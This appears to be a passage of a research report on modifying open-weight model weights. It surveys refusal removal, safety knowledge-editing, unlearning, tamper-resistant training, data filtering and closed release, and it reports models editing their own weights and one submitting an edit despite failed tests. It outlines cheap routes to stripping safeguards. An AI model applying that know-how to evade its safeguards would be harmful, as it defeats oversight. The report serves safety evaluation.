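The same group also let models edit themselves. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) gave four sizes of Qwen3.5 access to their own weights and to their marked answers on mathematics problems. The 2-billion-parameter model never made an edit. The 4-billion version kept adding changes that left it unable to solve any test problems, then withdrew them. The 9-billion version submitted an edit even though its own tests had gone badly, and its accuracy fell from 47.5 percent to zero.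 The 27-billion version raised its accuracy on unseen problems from 57.2 to 63.8 percent in the best of eight sessions. In five of the eight, it withdrew its edit.

Fan and colleagues started each of their eight sessions from the original weights, so the edit from session 8 replaced the one from session 2 instead of building on it. They present the sessions as a series in which accuracy only rises, but the series shows repeated attempts to edit the original model rather than the effect of accumulated edits.

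It also can't show that larger models are sturdier. Larger models were edited by larger editors, so the 27-billion-parameter model may have been better at judging when an edit had failed. It also had advantages over the smaller models. Its successful sessions used a shorter limit on answer length, which left time for more tests, and in the eight-session series the software checked each edit on reserved problems before the model could submit it. The model withdrew its edit in its first session, apparently the only one run under the same conditions as the smaller models' sessions.

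Another part of the study suggests that size alone gives a model little protection from damage. The researchers overwrote eight rows of one matrix in a copy of the 27-billion-parameter model with noise 200 times larger than the usual spread of its weights. The copy then solved almost nothing. The undamaged model found the fault and repaired it well enough for the copy to solve 33 percent of a set of text problems. Such noise is much cruder than any sensible edit, but the result shows that damaging a tiny part of a network can disable the whole network.

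An edited model can also look better than it is. Sato (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming Changes How an LLM Uses Python for Computational Biology*, had Claude Opus 5.5 make four separate edits to the 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, each from the original weights. In 600 paired tests, the edited versions gained 58 correct answers and lost 25. They also finished with a wrong answer 153 times, compared with 29 for the original, which more often failed to finish. On one problem, tested across ten edited versions, the share of runs that calculated the right value fell from 60% to 22%, while the share that submitted it rose from 0% to 18%. Someone checking only final answers would accept those edits, and any later edit would then start from a model that was worse at the calculation.

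### What carries over to a trillion parameters

The largest model in these experiments has 27 billion parameters, about a thirty-seventh as many as Kimi K2, and very few of the tests measured safety behaviour. The formulas carry over to K2 because each of its experts also ends in an output matrix that turns keys into values, but the thresholds don't. For example, Suresh and Hariharan's limit of about 5,000 edits depends on the width of the keys, the number of layers edited and the facts chosen for protection.

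A mixture-of-experts design could make repeated edits either more or less likely to interfere with each other. Despite K2's total size, the keys in each expert have only 2,048 entries, so one expert can protect at most 2,047 independent keys and still accept another edit that doesn't affect any of them. But K2 also has about 23,000 experts, and edits on different subjects may land in different experts and so avoid interfering, unless redundant experts or changes in routing make them interfere anyway. An experiment on a few billion parameters can't settle which effect would be larger at K2's size.

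Models break down under long sequences of edits, but this may not matter to someone who wants to remove refusals. Anthropic's edit of GLM-5.3 and Cracken AI's edit of K2 were each single projects, nowhere near thousands of successive edits, and a person who ruins a model can reload the original file and try again. The breakdown therefore gives released weights almost no protection.

The effect of repeated edits matters more to a developer who hopes to maintain a model by editing it. On the small models, a few dozen corrections with a recent method look safe enough if the developer tests each one. Thousands are risky, and the XSTest result suggests that refusals could suffer even if no edit targets them. Testing for that would take comparatively little compute. A developer making 5,000 edits in batches of 100 could check refusals after every batch in about 45 GPU-hours, based on the estimate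 of 0.9 GPU-hours a round for the hospital's tests.

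## Whether an edit can change one behaviour and leave the rest alone

Long runs of factual edits unintentionally weakened refusals, so it isn't enough to check that an edit changed the behaviour it targeted. Suppose the hospital has edited its model to send questions about doses to a pharmacist. Before patients use it, the engineers need to check that the model has stopped recommending doses, that it is as capable as before, and that its other safety behaviour is intact. They also need to check that all this holds when patients phrase things differently or talk to the model for an hour. Here, a modification is called safe if it passes all four tests.

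| What has to hold | Usual measure | What the measure can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The target behaviour changes | Refusal rate, or share of replies judged unsafe | Gibberish, evasions, harmful reasoning before a polite refusal |
| General ability holds | Scores on standard exams, summaries and trivia | Damage to ordinary conversation |
| Other safety behaviour holds | Tests of honesty, and of whether the model refuses harmless requests | Any behaviour that nobody thought to test |
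| The change survives new wording and long tasks | Fresh questions, new attack prompts, other languages, longer conversations | Work that runs for hours |

The measurements have to be separate because the same change that makes an edited model pass one test can make it fail another. For example, a model that refuses every request never recommends a dose, but it is also useless to the hospital.

### How a refusal rate misleads

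The crudest error is to count broken output as safe. In *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification*, Dong, Tang and colleagues (2026) found that several models edited to refuse harmful requests instead replied with text like "Car. Car. Car. Car." Safety classifiers rated these replies safe because they contained nothing harmful.

A model can also fail to answer a question without refusing. FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, put 221 questions written by US Army veterans to 31 public models and three military ones. They separated refusing from deflecting (changing the subject or staying vague), lacking the information, and returning a blank. One model, MiniMax M2, deflected 21 percent of the questions, which a count of outright refusals would miss. Like Cracken AI's pattern matching, their method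 can miss evasions, because it sends a reply to a judge model only if the reply contains a phrase such as "I can't". They had tried using the judge alone, but it often labelled full answers as refusals, typically because the content had triggered the judge's own safety training.

A model can also refuse less often without giving more useful help. Halloran (2026), in *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models*, weakened the safety training of six models. In one small reasoning model, fine-tuning reduced refusals from 81 to 35 percent, but the share of cyber-attack requests that the model usefully helped with also fell, from 81 to 60 percent.

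Edits to reasoning models are harder to assess, because the written steps may contain harmful material even when the model's final answer is a refusal. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) have the steps and the answer judged separately, and report how often either is unsafe. They leave missing answers out of the final-answer rate, since a model that never reached an answer hasn't refused. When they switched reasoning on in four sizes of Qwen3, without changing the weights, the share of unsafe final answers rose in all four, with the largest rise, from 32 to 41 percent, in the 1.7-billion-parameter version. Engineers who tested an edit with reasoning switched off could therefore easily overrate it.

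### Edits that make a model more cautious

Research on strengthening safety this way mostly builds on SafeEdit, a benchmark that Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing*. It combines 540 harmful questions in nine categories with 48 attack prompts, wrappers meant to stop a model from refusing. After editing a model on one question in one wrapper, the tester tries the question alone, the same question in a different wrapper, a different question in the same wrapper, and a different question in a different wrapper.

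An edit can work much less well on new prompts than on the prompts used for editing. One simple method, FT-L, raised a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2's share of safe replies to 98 percent on the editing prompts. When both the question and the wrapper around it were new, the edited model gave safe replies 39 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for the original model.

The team's own method, DINM, did much better. It compares the internal vectors that a safe and an unsafe reply produce, finds the layer where they differ most, and adjusts that layer's output matrix over a few steps to reduce

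$$c\,\big(-\log P_{\text{new}}(\text{safe reply} \mid \text{attack})\big) + \mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{new}} \,\Vert\, P_{\text{old}}\big)$$

The left-hand term shrinks as the safe reply becomes more likely. The KL term measures how far the model's word probabilities have moved on an ordinary question. The constant c sets the balance between the two terms. Researchers call this knowledge editing, though strictly it is a very short fine-tuning of one matrix on one harmful example.

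Averaged over the four variations, DINM raised the share of safe replies from 44 to 87 percent in Llama 2 and from 47 to 97 percent in a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. It also did better than ordinary safety training in a separate comparison on Mistral. Direct preference optimisation, using far more data, reached 94 percent safe replies but lowered the model's score on trivia questions from 51 to 6 percent. DINM reached 97 percent and lowered the trivia score only to 43 percent.

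DINM also ends every request with an instruction to give the right response if the request is reasonable. That instruction gave about half of the total gain without any change to the weights. Wang, Zhang and colleagues report that edited models sometimes repeated themselves or treated harmless questions as dangerous. When asked which city is the seat of the International Criminal Court, for example, they usually apologised and said they had no opinions.

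A direct weight edit can have a similar effect. *DELMAN* (Wang, Weng and colleagues, 2025) uses MEMIT's formula, but with a harmful word in place of the subject of a fact. It averages the keys that the word produces in several sentences, then searches for a value that makes the model reply safely to a harmful request containing that word. The search also penalises any change in how the model answers "What is …?" about the word, so that the model can still explain what a bomb is, for example.

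DELMAN sharply reduced the success of three kinds of attack on two 7-billion-parameter models, in many cases to zero, including on sets of requests not used for the edit. On MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, the edited Vicuna model scored 6.84 and the original scored 6.77. LED, a rival method, did best on some single tasks but cut the MT-Bench score to 3.70. DELMAN's weak point is probably its reliance on specific words. A request that describes something harmful without naming it may produce quite different keys, and "What is …?" is only one of many innocent ways to use a word.

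### What happened when others checked

Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Detoxification*, added a test that SafeEdit had lacked. They gave the original and edited models the same harmless instructions and scored how similar the replies were, with higher scores meaning more alike. Here are their results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3:

| | Safe replies to new attacks | Similarity on harmless instructions | Fluency | Trivia |
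|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 33% | – | 7.9 | 64.8 |
| DINM | 99% | 3.9 | 1.2 | 63.0 |
| ToxEdit | 99% | 95.4 | 8.1 | 62.7 |

The model edited with DINM could no longer hold a conversation, but it lost less than two points on trivia, so a developer who checked only exam scores would have approved it. The damage varied widely between models. On a Mistral model, DINM's similarity score was 66.

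Lu and colleagues' method, ToxEdit, avoids the problem by keeping both the original matrix and the edited one. A small classifier reads the model's internal vectors, and a switch sends suspicious requests through the edited matrix and everything else through the original. Without the classifier, similarity fell from 95 to 7, so the edit itself was not selective, and the model stayed useful only because most requests never reached the edited matrix. When the team left attack prompts out of the classifier's training, safe replies to new wrappers fell from 99 to 76 percent.

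Dong and colleagues tried DINM on six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. At a strong setting, unsafe replies almost disappeared, but nearly all the output from Llama 3 and both Mistral models was repetition. Gentler settings caused less repetition but left more unsafe replies. Only Qwen2-7B became safer without noticeable damage.

They then made ten safety edits in a row on each model and counted unsafe and repetitive replies after each one. The count fell steadily only in Llama 2. In one of the Mistral models, the edits seemed to interfere with each other and unsafe replies increased. Even Qwen2 got worse after eight edits. The survival of thousands of factual edits is evidently a poor guide to how well safety edits will hold up. Wang, Weng and colleagues report that successive DELMAN edits left earlier ones intact, but Dong's team didn't test that method.

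For most of the models, an edit made in English gave little protection against the same attacks in eight other languages. Qwen2 with DINM was again the main exception. In some cases, editing a model in a language other than English made it less safe in that language. A hospital whose patients write in Bengali or Hindi would have to test the edit in each language.

### Restoring safety after fine-tuning

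A related problem is restoring safety to a model that lost it during fine-tuning, or adding it to one that never had it. Many people download adapters, small sets of added weights that specialise a model in medicine or law, without knowing how they were trained. In *You Snooze, You Lose*, Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues (2026) attached such adapters to models that had no safety training of their own, and attacks succeeded about 70 percent of the time. When the adapter's training had included safety examples, attacks succeeded 1.4 percent of the time.

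One team trained a network to turn unsafe adapters into safe ones by rewriting their weights. It reduced attack success to 13 percent on average and kept 88 percent of the adapters' specialist knowledge. The base models had up to 72 billion parameters, the largest in the literature on strengthening safety this way. Applying the network takes a single pass over the adapter, but each base model needs its own network, trained on pairs of safe and unsafe adapters.

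Arazzi's team also compared the changes that make different adapters safe, and found that those for medicine and law point in almost unrelated directions, so a single standard correction doesn't fit every case. They found that a rewriting network could lower attack success simply by pushing every adapter towards the same generic safe version, which erased the adapters' expertise.

Latif and colleagues restored safety to a 3-billion-parameter reasoning model with a form of fine-tuning that needs no gradients. In each round, the program makes 30 copies of the model with small random changes, scores their replies, and moves the weights towards the changes that scored well. It also pulls the weights back towards their starting values to protect existing skills. The method needs no more GPU memory than running the model, and it used only 30 different training prompts. Unsafe output fell, and accuracy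 on a mathematics test largely held. But the same judge model scored the replies in training and in the final evaluation, so some of the gain may come from fitting that judge's scoring rather than from safer replies.

### Removing the knowledge instead

Refusal training affects whether a model will answer, while unlearning tries to remove its ability to answer. FAR.AI estimates dangerous capability by multiplying compliance by accuracy. If unlearning reduced the largest Llama's accuracy to 25 percent, the score expected from guessing among four options, the earlier estimate of 0.81 without safeguards would fall to 0.24.

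One common form of unlearning scrambles the model's internal vectors on hazardous text and holds them still on everything else. Where h and h′ are the vectors before and after the change and r is a fixed random vector, training reduces

$$\lVert h'(x_{\text{hazardous}}) - r \rVert^2 + \alpha\,\lVert h'(x_{\text{ordinary}}) - h(x_{\text{ordinary}}) \rVert^2$$

where α sets how strongly to protect ordinary text. The difficulty is that the two kinds of text overlap. Much of what makes a pathogen dangerous is also in textbooks for doctors, so a sharp cut in hazardous knowledge is likely to take some legitimate biology with it. Testing is awkward as well. A low score on multiple-choice questions might mean that the knowledge has gone, or only that the model can no longer express it in that form.

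Wang, Zhang and colleagues also tested Ext-Sub, an unlearning method that targets harmful behaviour. It compares a model with a deliberately harmful version, tries to isolate the harmful part of the difference, and subtracts that part from the model. Average safe replies rose from 44 to 59 percent in Llama 2 and from 47 to 53 percent in Mistral. These gains were far smaller than with DINM, and Llama's fluency score dropped from 6.7 to 4.1. When the researchers put the same questions in new wrappers, the edited Mistral gave fewer safe replies than the original.

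It is hard to say how much any of these methods erases. Wang and Zhang's team trained a probe to measure how "toxic" the edited layer was in Mistral. Ordinary safety training hardly changed the layer, and seemed to work by steering signals around it. DINM, which is meant to erase the toxic region, reduced the layer's toxicity by only 2.7 percent. The team calls its explanation of the mechanism hypothetical.

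### What weakened safety training did to other abilities

Studies of weakened models give some of the best measurements of side effects, because they test many abilities before and after a single change. Halloran compared three ordinary models with three reasoning models built on related networks. These are the results of direct weight edits:

| Model | Refusals before | Refusals after | Average loss on seven general tests |
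|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 99% | 39% | 0.6% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 98% | 10% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 81% | 22% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3 reasoning, 4 billion | 81% | 71% | 5.4% |
| Llama 3.1 reasoning, 8 billion | 45% | 26% | 1.1% |
| Qwen2.5 reasoning, 14 billion | 39% | 27% | 5.5% |

The edits changed the reasoning models' refusals less and damaged their abilities more. This fits the idea that written-out reasoning makes it harder to change refusals without affecting other behaviour, but doesn't prove it, because the reasoning models were also trained differently and two of them refused fewer than half of the requests before the edits.

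Fine-tuning reduced the six models' general performance by 13.4 percent on average, compared with 2.2 percent for the edits. When the models summarised long conversations, the share of summaries with factual errors rose by 41 percentage points after fine-tuning and fell by about 2 after the edits. Halloran then trained the edited models further on ordinary, harmless instructions. This reduced their success at devising attacks on other models by 37.5 percent on average, without a large loss of accuracy or general ability.

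FitzGerald and colleagues measured how the damage grows with the strength of the edit. They work for EdgeRunner AI, a company that builds models for soldiers, who may have good reason to ask about explosives or terrorist tactics. Its 20-billion-parameter model answered only 3 percent of the veterans' questions. The team produced a series of edited versions, each of which gave up more or less of the original behaviour:

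| Questions answered | Military tasks | General tests | TruthfulQA | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 69.5% | −2.0% | −2.3% | −13.0% | +0.3% |
| 79.6% | −4.8% | −3.0% | −13.9% | +0.6% |
| 89.6% | −8.5% | −4.1% | −15.1% | +0.2% |
| 93.1% | −14.3% | −5.6% | −17.3% | +0.8% |
| 82.7% | −34.2% | −10.3% | −21.8% | −1.7% |

Editing removed most of the refusals with little damage to the model's other abilities, but removing the last few did much more damage. After the strongest edit in the series, the model did far worse at its job and also answered fewer questions. FitzGerald's team considers the losses near full compliance unacceptable, and argues that a military model should never receive the part of safety training that produces these refusals.

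The model's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, fell much more than its scores on the other general tests. TruthfulQA is the closest of these tests to a test of honesty, so the developer could not have safely assumed that removing refusals left the rest of the model's safety behaviour unaffected. One possible reason for the drop is that rejecting a false premise and refusing a harmful request depend on some of the same weights, but the study doesn't test this.

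### Whether side effects are predictable

For a single model, the average loss is fairly predictable. Stronger edits did more damage throughout most of EdgeRunner's series, so a developer could stop strengthening the edit while the damage was still acceptable.

Predicting from one model to another is much less reliable. FitzGerald and colleagues also tested an edited version of Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. The edit changed the model's word probabilities very little on sample prompts, by 0.10 on the KL measure, yet scores on general tests fell by 12.3 percent. EdgeRunner's edit, in the top row of the table, changed them by 0.43, and scores fell by 2.3 percent. Mathematics scores fell by 18 percent in Gemma but hardly changed in EdgeRunner's model.

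The team also could not explain which questions an edited model would get wrong. When they read through failures, they found reasoning of the usual length that was wrong more often, with no clear pattern.

Side effects are hard to foresee in detail, but this is already true at 12 and 20 billion parameters, and there is little sign that they get harder to foresee as models grow. FAR.AI found that fine-tuning harmed larger models' answers less. GLM-5.3 kept its science scores after Anthropic's edit, and Cracken AI changed Kimi K2's refusals about cybersecurity more than its refusals on other subjects. Neither of those two projects covered all four tests. For instance, nobody has shown that an edit to a trillion-parameter model leaves its honesty intact, or that the change lasts through a long task.

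### What a finite test can establish

A 2 percent drop in a model's average score could mean that it has become slightly less reliable at everything, or that it now always fails on one kind of question in fifty. An average can also hide a loss on one test behind a gain on another. In the 93.1 percent row of EdgeRunner's series, the model improved by 5.8 percent at following instructions but got worse at resisting misconceptions. Comparing the original and edited models answer by answer reveals more than comparing their total scores.

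Rare failures may not appear in a test at all. If a model fails on a fraction p of requests, the chance that it passes n independent trials without a single failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still produce a clean run at least 5 percent of the time is therefore

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a model passes all 300 trials, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 1 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The hospital's engineers could therefore see correct referrals for 300 questions about doses and still be unable to rule out that the model recommends a dose once in every hundred such questions. At 5,000 questions a day, that would be 50 patients. With the 50 test items that Dong and colleagues used in their first experiments, a perfect score would only show that the failure rate is probably below about 6 percent.

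The problem is worse in long tasks. A model that breaks a rule in 1 percent of steps, independently each time, has a 37 percent chance of getting through 100 steps without breaking it.

At the earlier estimate of 0.9 GPU-hours for 2,000 questions, running 300,000 questions would take about 135 GPU-hours, or roughly $370 at mid-October prices. If the model failed none of them, the limit on the failure rate would fall to 1 in 100,000. Meeting the formula's assumptions is harder than paying for more trials. The trials must be independent, and 300 rewordings of ten questions are not. The judge must also be accurate enough. SafeEdit's classifier, which is right about 97 percent of the time, is too inaccurate to distinguish a failure rate of 1 percent from one of 1 in 100,000.

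The questions must also resemble what people will really ask. Engineers can sample past conversations to estimate how the model will treat ordinary patients, but attackers choose their questions deliberately. An attacker searching for the one wording in a million that gets past an edit may find it quickly, and any number of random tests could miss a planted trigger phrase.

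## Whether developers can make modification expensive

Developers can't stop people from editing weights they have published, but they may be able to make it more expensive. It is still cheap, since changing Kimi K2.5's safety behaviour cost under $500. Developers can try to train safeguards that survive later changes, leave hazardous material out of the training data, or keep the weights private.

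A model is harder to modify for harmful use if it lacks the relevant knowledge than if it has the knowledge but refuses to use it. Removing a model's refusals restores its full capability at once. If the model never learned the material, an attacker gains little by making it compliant and must also teach it the material, which takes good data as well as computing.

### Training safeguards to survive later changes

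Developers usually train models to refuse harmful requests during post-training, but they could start during pretraining. In safety pretraining, which Maini and colleagues introduced in 2025, the developer removes text that a classifier rates as unsafe, rewrites some unsafe passages as educational ones, tags harmful content, and includes conversations in which a model refuses. Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025) compared, in *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, six versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with different combinations of these steps. They gave each version 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests, before and after steering it away from refusing.

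After steering, the version with all the ingredients still refused most of the harmful requests. A version trained only on safe and rewritten text refused the most before steering, but then lost many of its refusals. Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that refusal training is the most fragile safeguard when used alone. But none of their six versions used refusal training alone, so the evidence for that conclusion comes mainly from ordinary models such as Llama 3.3, which lost many of its refusals.

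Resistance to steering doesn't guarantee resistance to changes in the weights. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, fine-tuned several of Maini's models and found that the safety-pretrained ones were not consistently harder to change than unfiltered ones. Similarly, the Qwen3 model in the steering study lost no refusals, but Halloran's weight edits removed most refusals from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

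A more direct approach is to rehearse attacks during training. If W stands for the weights and A(W) for the weights after a simulated attack, the developer looks for weights that minimise

$$\text{average over } A \text{ of } \text{harm}(A(W)) + \lambda\,\text{error}(W)$$

The harm term measures how readily the attacked model helps with harmful requests, the error term measures how badly the unattacked model does ordinary work, and λ sets the balance between them. Each rehearsal adds computing, so developers can run only short ones, and they can rehearse only the attacks they have thought of. An attacker can run a longer attack or a different one. O'Brien and colleagues left one prominent method of this kind out of their experiments because it was expensive and delicate, and earlier tests had found that it made models less fluent and still left them vulnerable to fine-tuning.

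*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest independent check. They attacked 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five copies of Llama 3 that other researchers had hardened in different ways. They tried nine kinds of attack with 40 trials of each, and counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90 percent of its score on a general exam. At least one attack succeeded against each model. They scored harmful replies from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing they were, and the most harmful result for each model was above 0.74.

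Researchers who propose a defence often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps. According to a review that Hossain and colleagues cite, the best defences withstand only several hundred when other people test them. At the speed of the fine-tuning runs in *Deep Ignorance*, 500 steps on a 7-billion-parameter model would take less than two GPU-hours, or about $10. Part of the discrepancy is probably because a team testing its own defence may try a few standard attacks, whereas an attacker can keep varying one until it works.

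### Leaving hazardous material out of the training data

O'Brien and colleagues got much better results by filtering the training data. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, after removing text about biology that could help someone make a weapon. A keyword search found nothing suspect in more than 90 percent of the documents. The strictest filter discarded the rest, while a milder one used a small classifier to keep the harmless ones in the last phase of training. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated tests.

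The team estimates that filtering took less than 1 percent of the arithmetic needed for training. The filtering run used 80 H100s for a day and a half, or about 2,900 GPU-hours. Kimi K2 was trained on 28 times as much text, so the same filter would take about 81,000 GPU-hours. That is only 3 percent of the GPU-hours DeepSeek reports for pre-training V3, so a large developer could easily afford it.

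The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The protection held for 10,000 steps, more than ten times what earlier defences had withstood. This is the strongest published result for any protection on released weights, but the fine-tuning took only 17 hours on two H200s, which would cost about $180 at Nebius's October price. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands more.

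They expect good data to be harder to get than computing power. The biology texts they used for the attack came from a project whose datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and the texts were fairly harmless. They suggest that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find expert help. If so, filtering raises the attacker's costs from a small bill for renting GPUs to a much larger one for skilled labour. Nobody has measured how much data an attacker would need.

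The same experiments compared filtering with a form of unlearning that scrambles a model's internal vectors on hazardous text:

| Test | Unlearning | Filtered training data |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on unrelated, harmless text | Protection soon wears off | Protection holds |
| Fine-tuning on relevant biology | Gives way much earlier | Holds for 10,000 steps |
| Relevant information supplied with the question | Protection holds | Protection fails |
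| Combined attacks | Fails | Fails |

Using both defences made the models more robust in some tests, but didn't save them from the combined attacks.

The third row gives the main objection to filtering, which is that a model can use information it never learned if someone supplies it. Many models now come with a search tool that could supply it. O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a search can find the information, a person could find it without the model. That is only partly reassuring, because the model might still explain and combine what it finds. Human experts search their own field better than novices do, so a model without the background knowledge might also search less well. But *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports no direct test of this in large models, and no tamper-resistant defence against supplied information.

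O'Brien and colleagues think filtering works for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as being abusive or going along with harmful requests. A model can write a fraudulent email, for example, without knowing any rare facts. Cyber-attacks are probably also hard to prevent this way, because they draw on the same programming knowledge that makes a model useful to software engineers.

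More recent experiments, on smaller models, have made filtering more effective. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) compared removing individual tokens from the training data with removing whole documents, using medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. After token filtering, their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. After document filtering, it did as well as one trained with about 1/30 of the compute. Both kinds of filtering had more effect in larger models, across a range that started at 61 million parameters.

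An attacker wouldn't have to spend 7,000 times as much, though, because fine-tuning starts from a model already trained on English and general biology. When Rathi and Radford tested fine-tuning directly, filtering was ten times as robust as a leading unlearning method. Despite some researchers' fears, filtering didn't make it harder to train the model to refuse medical questions.

Glarou and Jaggi (*DETER*, 2026) added active suppression to a filtered training run. Between ordinary training steps, they adjusted the weights to make the model worse at predicting medical text. At 1 billion parameters, the resulting model needed over 20 times as much medical fine-tuning as a model trained with filtering alone to catch up with an unfiltered model.

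Nobody seems to have published a dedicated test of filtering on a model larger than 6.9 billion parameters. The closest evidence comes from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with about 120 billion parameters. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI filtered hazardous biosecurity text out of the model's training data and roughly halved several biology datasets. It also reports that gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that was trained on the full biology data. This suggests that a partial cut achieves little, but it is weak evidence against filtering, because halving a dataset is very different from removing it and the two models may differ in other ways.

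Filtering can also remove knowledge people want. The 1.8-billion-parameter model scored near chance on two medical exams, so a hospital would have no use for it. Filtering out weapons-related biology is narrower, but it still removes some legitimate virology. Developers have to filter the data before pre-training, so filtering can't protect K2, GLM-5.3 or any other model whose weights are already public.

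### Keeping the weights closed

Outsiders who can't reach a model's weights have to go through the provider's service, where the provider can screen requests and close accounts.

No published figure for closed-weight models is comparable to the 10,000 steps in *Deep Ignorance*, because outsiders can't run that experiment on them. The nearest comparison is in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in which an automated system searched for text that would hijack a model as it handled emails and documents. The closed US models withstood more attempts than GLM-5.2, which withstood more than the other open-weight models. But these attacks were made through text, so the result applies only to attackers who can't access the weights.

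Rathi and Radford write that even the classifiers around closed models fail against prompts that take little effort to find, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) makes the same point about heavily protected models. Customers who fine-tune a closed model through its provider can sometimes override its safeguards too. Closed models may also help people add harmful abilities to open ones. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) cites research suggesting that a safeguarded model's answers can serve as training data for this.

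Keeping one model closed also restricts access to a dangerous ability only until an open-weight model acquires it. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, had cyber abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. GLM-5.2's overall ability matched that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released the previous December. These comparisons suggest that keeping the models closed delayed open access to such abilities by about four to six months. That delay can be valuable if software companies use it to fix the flaws that the closed model finds.

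Researchers are also looking for ways to publish most of a model and withhold the dangerous part. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments that confine chosen abilities to separate modules, which the developer can leave out of the release. Other researchers propose encrypting the weights so that the model runs only with permission. Researchers have demonstrated the modules only at small scale, and nobody has shown that encryption works on the largest models.

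### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers altered the model in the way they expected a capable attacker would. Developers had usually reported how often a new open-weight model refused harmful requests. Wallace and colleagues argue that these refusal rates describe only the released version, and that determined attackers will use an altered one.

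The researchers imagined an attacker with technical skill, specialist data and at least $1 million to spend on GPU time, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. That budget is more than 200 times what Anthropic spent on editing GLM-5.3. Fine-tuning brought refusals close to zero while preserving the model's general abilities. The researchers then spent most of their effort on making the model as good as possible at biology and cyber-attacks, in effect assuming that refusals offered no protection and testing how much further an attacker could go.

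OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two questions that guided the release. The first question was whether attackers could raise the model to the company's "High" level of risk, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that they could not, in either biology or cybersecurity. The second question was whether the release would significantly advance the biological abilities of open-weight models. On most tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well.

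The altered gpt-oss beat o3, a closed model rated below High, by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and did worse than o3 on the others. In tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it did about as well as o3 and scored 3 to 5 points higher than a version of DeepSeek's R1 with web access. OpenAI hadn't fine-tuned the rival open-weight models in the same way, so the comparison with them probably overstates how much gpt-oss added.

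OpenAI set the threshold, ran most of the tests and made the decision, and it had an interest in releasing the model. The result also describes what its researchers could do in mid-2025, but people can apply better methods to the same weights for years.

Asking whether each model advances the frontier can also miss a large rise in total risk over many releases, because each may be only slightly more dangerous than the best model already available. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers review the cumulative trend as well as each release. An absolute limit like OpenAI's High level also helps, because it doesn't change when a competitor releases a more capable model.

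### What the US government has tested

CAISI completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 in July 2026. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, and common tricks for getting round refusals often made its answers less detailed. But it never refused the ten tasks that involved developing a working exploit and had no openly malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the US models did.

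CAISI warns that, however well a model resists such tricks, "safeguards for open-weight models can be circumvented when self-hosted". It therefore describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2. This warning is a general judgement, as CAISI didn't test a version with the trained refusals removed. It therefore didn't measure what removing them would cost or what the altered model could do.

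The assessment is therefore less informative than OpenAI's test of gpt-oss. When CAISI measures the abilities of closed US models, it already switches off their outer filters to see the most the models can do. Testing an altered copy of an open-weight model would serve the same purpose. The few thousand dollars that Anthropic reports for GLM-5.3 would add little to a government testing budget, though CAISI would also need staff with the right skills.

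### The dispute over open release

If safeguards are cheap to remove, a developer that relies on them may underestimate the danger of publishing a model. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend judging an open-weight model by the most a well-resourced attacker could get it to do. They advise publishing the weights freely only if the likely altered versions also pose an acceptable risk. For riskier models, they suggest a staged release or access only for approved users, and for the most dangerous ones, withholding the weights.

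Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, produced the framework jointly, and they have something to lose from its recommendation. Many attackers won't need to alter a model themselves. According to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, one hosting site listed over 6,000 models with their refusals edited out in 2026, up from about 600 in 2024.

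Z.ai presents GLM-5.3 as an example of careful release. Chosen security partners tested the model first, online access followed, and the company published the weights last. This gave defenders a head start but did not make the weights harder to change, and Kumari reports altered versions within days of the launch. Staging also only delays a release unless the developer specifies what result would lead it to keep the weights private, which Z.ai's account doesn't do.

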